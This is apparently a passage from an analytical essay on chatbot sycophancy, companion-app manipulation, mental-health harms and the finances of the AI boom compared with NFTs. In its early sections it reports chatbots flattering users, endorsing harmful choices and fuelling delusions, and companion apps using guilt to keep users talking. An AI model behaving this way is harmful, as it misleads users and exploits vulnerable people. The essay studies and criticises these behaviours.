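Further training then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behavior. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. If training ran its full course, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would flatter the user about 98 percent of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become consistent behavior in the chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found evidence of such a preference. In the comparisons it examined, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

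OpenAI encountered this problem after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version praised almost anything, and some users posted examples of it congratulating them on giving up their medication. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

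Flattery can mislead people who reason well. Kip Currier's ethics blog quotes a summary of a simulation by Chandra and colleagues (2026), in which an ideally rational user who talks to a sycophantic chatbot spirals into confident false belief. This happened even when the chatbot could only say true things. For example, if five facts each double the odds that a user's theory is true and five others each halve them, the ten facts cancel out. But if the chatbot mentions only the five favorable facts, the odds rise from even to 32 to 1, or 97 percent. Warning the simulated user about the flattery did not remove the effect.

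*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

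### Keeping people talking

The clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. About four times in ten, the apps replied with tactics to keep the user talking, such as guilt or hints of a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger kept people talking more than enjoyment did. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, never used these tactics, so a company can evidently choose to avoid them.

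General assistants are a harder case. A user who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more with every message. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. But in February 2026 it started testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which give it a reason to want more of its users' time. 404 Media's *Google Employees Meme About How Bad Their AI Is* describes an internal Microsoft document about wanting to "make people addicted" to a new AI assistant, which is hard to read innocently.

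American courts have begun to treat addictive design as a harm. Chestnut Health Systems' *The Invisible Hand of AI Addiction* (2026) describes the case of a young woman who blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube for her addiction and depression. A Los Angeles jury found against the platforms' owners three weeks after Johnston's episode. The case was about social media, but lawyers can try the same argument against chatbots.

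### What the cases and the studies establish

On Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre* (2025), the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré described "AI psychosis" as a severe crisis involving delusions and mania that develops as someone talks to a chatbot, but stressed that it is not a medical diagnosis. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who came to believe he was living in a simulation, stopped eating and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, mentions a 76-year-old who never returned home from a trip to "visit" a Meta chatbot persona, and a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide.

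In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. In several cases, the transcripts show the chatbot encouraging the delusion. But the cases don't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and people who are becoming ill may seek out a chatbot because it will keep replying for as long as they want to talk.

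OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent had conversations that indicated suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures estimate how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it made worse. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University, led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients and reported in 2026 that 38 of them had used chatbots in ways that may have harmed them, most often by feeding delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians rarely ask about chatbots and, as the Butler Eagle's *ChatGPT’s mental health costs are adding up* points out, people use them in private.

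Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026) and found that daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. This may simply be because unhappy people use chatbots more. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tried to get around this problem by randomly assigning 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made only modest differences. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, and no group went without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't settle whether using chatbots makes people feel worse.

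The best-known study of what AI is "doing to our brains" is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most could not quote from an essay they had just finished. One would expect this when software does the writing. The results are a good reason for students to write their own essays, but not evidence of lasting damage.

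A well-designed chatbot may even help. Maximum Fun's *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health* is an interview with Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot. In their 2025 trial of 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among people who used it for four weeks, far more than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, whereas the chatbots in 404 Media's *Meta's AI Chatbots Are a Disaster* posed as licensed therapists and had no such staff.

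Together, the studies give good evidence that flattery distorts people's judgment and that some companion apps manipulate their users. Chatbots have very probably worsened some individual crises, but nobody has shown that they have damaged the mental health of the population as a whole. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* notes that the same question about social media is still unsettled after many more years of research.

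### Why trust the chief executives least?

The description of the March episode calls the heads of AI companies "the people you should trust the least". The best support for this comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who reported that OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update had shown that users were more likely to come back daily to the new version. The staff who check the model's tone thought it was too sycophantic, but the company released it anyway. An earlier warning came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, though he was back within five days.

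The companies have responded to their critics with both changes and denials. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In the teenager's case it denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Character.AI, which a Florida mother had sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide, barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In a Guardian report that Currier excerpts, the company attributed the decision to "the evolving landscape around AI and teens", with no reference to the lawsuit.

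The word "least" is too strong. The admission about thumbs-up ratings and the estimate of users in crisis both came from OpenAI, and they are more believable because they were embarrassing. Johnston's advice is sound for claims that outsiders can't check. Only OpenAI can see what hundreds of millions of people say to ChatGPT, so when Altman says that a new model is safer for vulnerable users, the public has to take his word for it.

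### From prophecy to products

Two other episodes connect the one on images with the one on mental health. *How Right-Wing Tech Billionaires Took Over The World* (2025) covers technology companies in general and says they are embracing "fascist authoritarianism", or are at least comfortable with it. This extends the earlier claim about who likes AI images to the people who sell the software. The January 2026 episode on data centers says the construction props up an AI economy "that most people don't want and have no use for".

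That last phrase, "no use for", fits badly with an episode six weeks later about people who can't stop using chatbots. Glaros says in *Study links daily AI use to higher risk of depression & anxiety* that more than 65 percent of people regularly use AI. The phrase is wrong, though many of these users may dislike the industry and still find its products useful.

The show's focus changed considerably in under three years. In 2023 its description portrayed the rich as believers in a theory about the end of civilization, and by 2026 the show portrayed them as selling a product that its writers thought was making people ill. The writers remained suspicious of their motives, but the later complaints are easier to test because they concern pictures, contracts and conversations that already exist.

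## The comparison with crypto and NFTs, and the boom's finances up to December 2026

Critics of the AI boom often compare it to the 2021 and early 2022 craze for NFTs (non-fungible tokens), tradable blockchain records linked to items such as digital images. The comparison would suit Johnston, but the published descriptions of his AI episodes don't show that he has made it. The June 14, 2023, description from Some More News mentions neither crypto nor investors. The only chapter title about money in the January 8, 2025, episode by Bell and Barnes is "Corporations just want cheap stuff", which is about AI's customers rather than its investors. The show's clearest claim about investment, in the description of the January 21, 2026, episode, is that data center construction is propping up the AI economy.

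The show released 76 episodes in 2021 and 2022, according to TheTVDB. It had plenty of chances to cover NFTs before ChatGPT appeared, but it is unclear whether it did.

Other critics have made the comparison at length, some of them early on. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who has become one of the boom's best-known financial critics, was a guest on Tomlin and Piancey's *Toilet Apes and other NFT Exploitation* (2022), a podcast episode about why NFTs were popular and why they had so little substance. They recorded it ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

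### What the two booms share

Some of the same people and companies were involved in both crypto and generative AI. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, started out mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sam Altman co-founded Worldcoin, a project that gave people crypto tokens for having their eyes scanned. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm backed OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, and later OpenAI. FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

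This doesn't prove much, because venture capitalists put money into most new technologies and expect many of their investments to fail. FTX's investment in Anthropic also turned out well. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay its customers. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, roughly twenty times its value at the time of the sale.

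Both booms have also relied on promises that far exceeded the existing business. NFT promoters said artists would collect a royalty whenever a buyer resold their work, but in August 2023 OpenSea announced it would stop enforcing royalties. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages about $175 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was then about $20 billion. Three months later OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.

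Fear of missing out appears in both the crypto and AI booms. An FTX commercial during the 2022 Super Bowl showed the comedian Larry David rejecting the wheel, the light bulb and finally crypto, then urged viewers not to be like him. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that spending too little on AI was a much greater risk than spending too much. That may be true for Google and still be a bad rule for the industry, because several companies are each building enough to win a race they can't all win. According to a summary by the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots, the investor Paul Kedrosky similarly thinks the apparent stakes of the race are causing "an unsustainable investment binge".

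The AI boom most resembles crypto and NFTs in its dependence on new money. An NFT pays no income, so its owner can profit only by finding someone who will pay more. A share in an AI company is a claim on future profits, but a company that spends more than it earns needs new investors or lenders to pay its bills. Some of that money returns to the investors who supplied it. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced an arrangement of this kind with OpenAI in September 2025, for up to $100 billion. The following February, it agreed to a smaller investment of $30 billion.

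NFT traders used a cruder method called wash trading, in which they sold tokens to themselves at high prices to earn marketplace rewards. An AI company at least gets chips it can use to serve customers. But in both cases the sales figures overstate demand from outsiders, which gives some support to the show's remark about construction propping up the AI economy.

### Traders and users

The NFT Nick Show, an enthusiasts' podcast, recorded how fast the NFT market grew. In March 2021 a work by the digital artist Beeple sold for $69 million and set off a rush of buying. OpenSea handled $325 million of trades that July and $578 million in the first ten days of August. Monthly trading across all marketplaces reached about $17 billion in January 2022 and fell to $466 million by September, a drop of 97 percent, according to Dune Analytics figures that Bloomberg published. Wash trading had inflated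 the January total, so the real fall was smaller, but the market did not recover. CryptoSlam, another data company, counted about $5.6 billion in sales for 2025, about the same monthly rate as in September 2022.

ChatGPT, by contrast, has grown. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That is more than two thousand times the number of active traders OpenSea had at its peak, which was around half a million a month. Most people bought NFTs hoping that the price would rise, and they left when it stopped rising. ChatGPT's users can't resell their conversations at a profit, so they must want the conversations themselves or help with tasks such as homework.

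Only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users had a subscription in 2025, but OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion that year and had reached $2 billion a month by March 2026. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Its annualized revenue, which is a recent month's sales projected over a year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Annualized figures overstate a year's revenue if customers leave, but the tripling of Anthropic's sales in about four months shows that people have a use for its product.

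Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* advises readers to "Think railroads, not crypto". That comparison is right for customers, but it isn't reassuring for investors. In the depression that began in 1893, the trains kept running, but companies owning about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt.

### Zitron's argument about costs

Zitron accepts that people use chatbots but argues that running them loses too much money. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a debate with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, he said AI models cost five to ten times the revenue they bring in. OpenAI's reported results for 2025 don't support a ratio that high. Its spending exceeded its revenue of about $13 billion by about $8 billion, which puts the ratio at roughly 1.6.

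He would answer, correctly, that this leaves out the data centers other companies are building for OpenAI. Documents he published in his newsletter the same month were better evidence. According to them, OpenAI paid Microsoft $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to run its models, not counting the cost of training new ones. That was probably close to its entire revenue for those months. Most new internet services could serve an extra user for almost nothing, but every chatbot answer uses computing time, and long tasks use a lot. A company in that position can't become profitable by adding users unless it also raises prices or makes each answer cheaper to produce.

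Chinese developers showed that models could be much cheaper. Ed Zitron argued on WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* that the Chinese company DeepSeek had disproved the American belief that good models needed the most expensive chips and the biggest data centers. Investors seemed to agree on January 27, 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. But Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and instead of cutting spending, American companies built more data centers than before.

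Zitron has been less accurate about timing than about finances. In his first podcast monologue of the year, he predicted "the year of reckonings for the AI bubble" (Zitron, 2026). By early December share prices had fallen somewhat, but there had been no crash, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19. A listing makes his kind of work easier, because a listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter. It also lets early investors sell to the public, including people whose pension funds buy shares automatically.

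Other doubters have changed their minds. Derek Thompson believed in the bubble for most of 2025. In his introduction to *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), his interview with Kedrosky for The Ringer, he said new agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had persuaded him otherwise. Kedrosky was not persuaded, although he called the railroads an "entirely defensible infrastructure build-out". They disagree less than it seems, since agents can be worth paying for without being worth what investors have spent on them.

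### Who is paying for the data centers

The largest sums come from established companies with other businesses. The table compares the cash three of them generated in 2025 with the 2026 capital spending they announced in late January and early February.

| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $165 billion | $175–185 billion |
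| Meta | $116 billion | $115–135 billion |

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The plans total about $500 billion, against $420 billion of cash. To recover one year's spending over five years, the three companies would need about $100 billion a year beyond their running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $54 billion a year in the spring of 2026, before their own expenses. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google and Meta also use AI to sell advertising and Amazon rents computers to thousands of other customers. But the three companies will also have to recover another year's spending on top of the first.

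Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England thought borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it harder to tell who would lose money if a borrower failed. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

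Central banks are expected to warn about risks, and this one did not predict a crash. Still, its warning concerns the most important difference between the AI and NFT booms, which is how widely the losses would spread. When NFT prices collapsed, the losses fell mainly on the people who owned them. PBS News Hour's *Has AI's explosive growth in 2025 created a bubble?* (2025) notes that AI spending was playing a big role in US economic growth. A sudden stop in that spending would therefore hurt builders, lenders and pension savers, including those who have never used a chatbot.

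How far the damage spread would depend on which company failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit* asks whether there is an AI bubble "or just an OpenAI bubble". Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025 and could survive writing off a bad investment. OpenAI has no older business to fall back on, and suppliers such as Oracle have borrowed heavily to build for it. Demand for computing still looked strong in mid-2026. AI Inside's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Is Mythos for Plebes* mentions that Google was paying SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power. Google has some of the world's largest data centers and would be unlikely to pay for more capacity if its own were sitting unused.

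### How a useful technology can be overpriced

The dot-com crash is the best-known case of investors being right about a technology but wrong about its price. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology stocks, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, while the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to about 60 percent.

A share price is a company's profit per share multiplied by the number of years' profit that investors will pay for. If they pay for 150 years' profit and later pay for only 20, profits have to grow 7.5-fold to keep the price the same. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at well over 100 times its annual profit. Its sales have since tripled, but its shares did not return to their old high until December 2025.

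OpenAI's valuation has become less extreme relative to its revenue. At the start of 2023 it was close to 150 times expected revenue. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, almost thirty times the early 2023 valuation but only about 35 times its annualized revenue. That multiple is still very high, and revenue is a generous measure for a company that loses money. But sales have grown faster than the valuation, which is the opposite of what happens when hype alone drives a boom.

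The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when share prices fall, thinks the comparison with 2000 is too favorable to AI. Pod Street Week summarizes him as saying that AI is a larger version of the telecom bubble of the late 1990s. He thinks companies are committing far more capital to AI than they did to telecom, though he doesn't expect the technology to fail.

### What would be left

Cory Doctorow's essay "What Kind of Bubble Is AI?", published in the science fiction magazine *Locus* in December 2023, took it for granted that AI was a bubble and asked what it would leave behind. The dot-com bubble left cheap servers and a generation of young people who had learned to build websites. The telecom company WorldCom collapsed in a huge accounting fraud, but its fiber-optic cable stayed in the ground for others to use. Doctorow thought crypto would leave almost nothing of value.

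He expected AI to leave behind some useful skills and small models that run on ordinary computers, but doubted that the big models would survive. He argued that uses where mistakes are acceptable don't bring in enough money to cover their running costs. For better-paid work where they aren't, such as driving cars or reading medical scans, a company has to employ someone to check the output and so loses the savings it hoped for.

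Doctorow's dilemma was a good argument in 2023, but it assumed that checking work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. That is often false in programming, where a developer can run automated tests in seconds. This helps explain why coding was one of the first uses that businesses paid large amounts for. The dilemma still applies to work that only an expert can check, such as a legal opinion, though less so as models make fewer mistakes.

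The equipment and buildings the AI boom leaves behind could be less useful than WorldCom's. Fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, while AI companies replace chips when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. Cloud companies generally assume that their servers last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two or three years was more realistic. A shorter lifespan would greatly reduce reported profits, because $100 billion of chips costs about $17 billion a year when spread over six years and about $33 billion a year over three. The buildings and their power connections will last much longer, and so will the models that developers have released for anyone to download.
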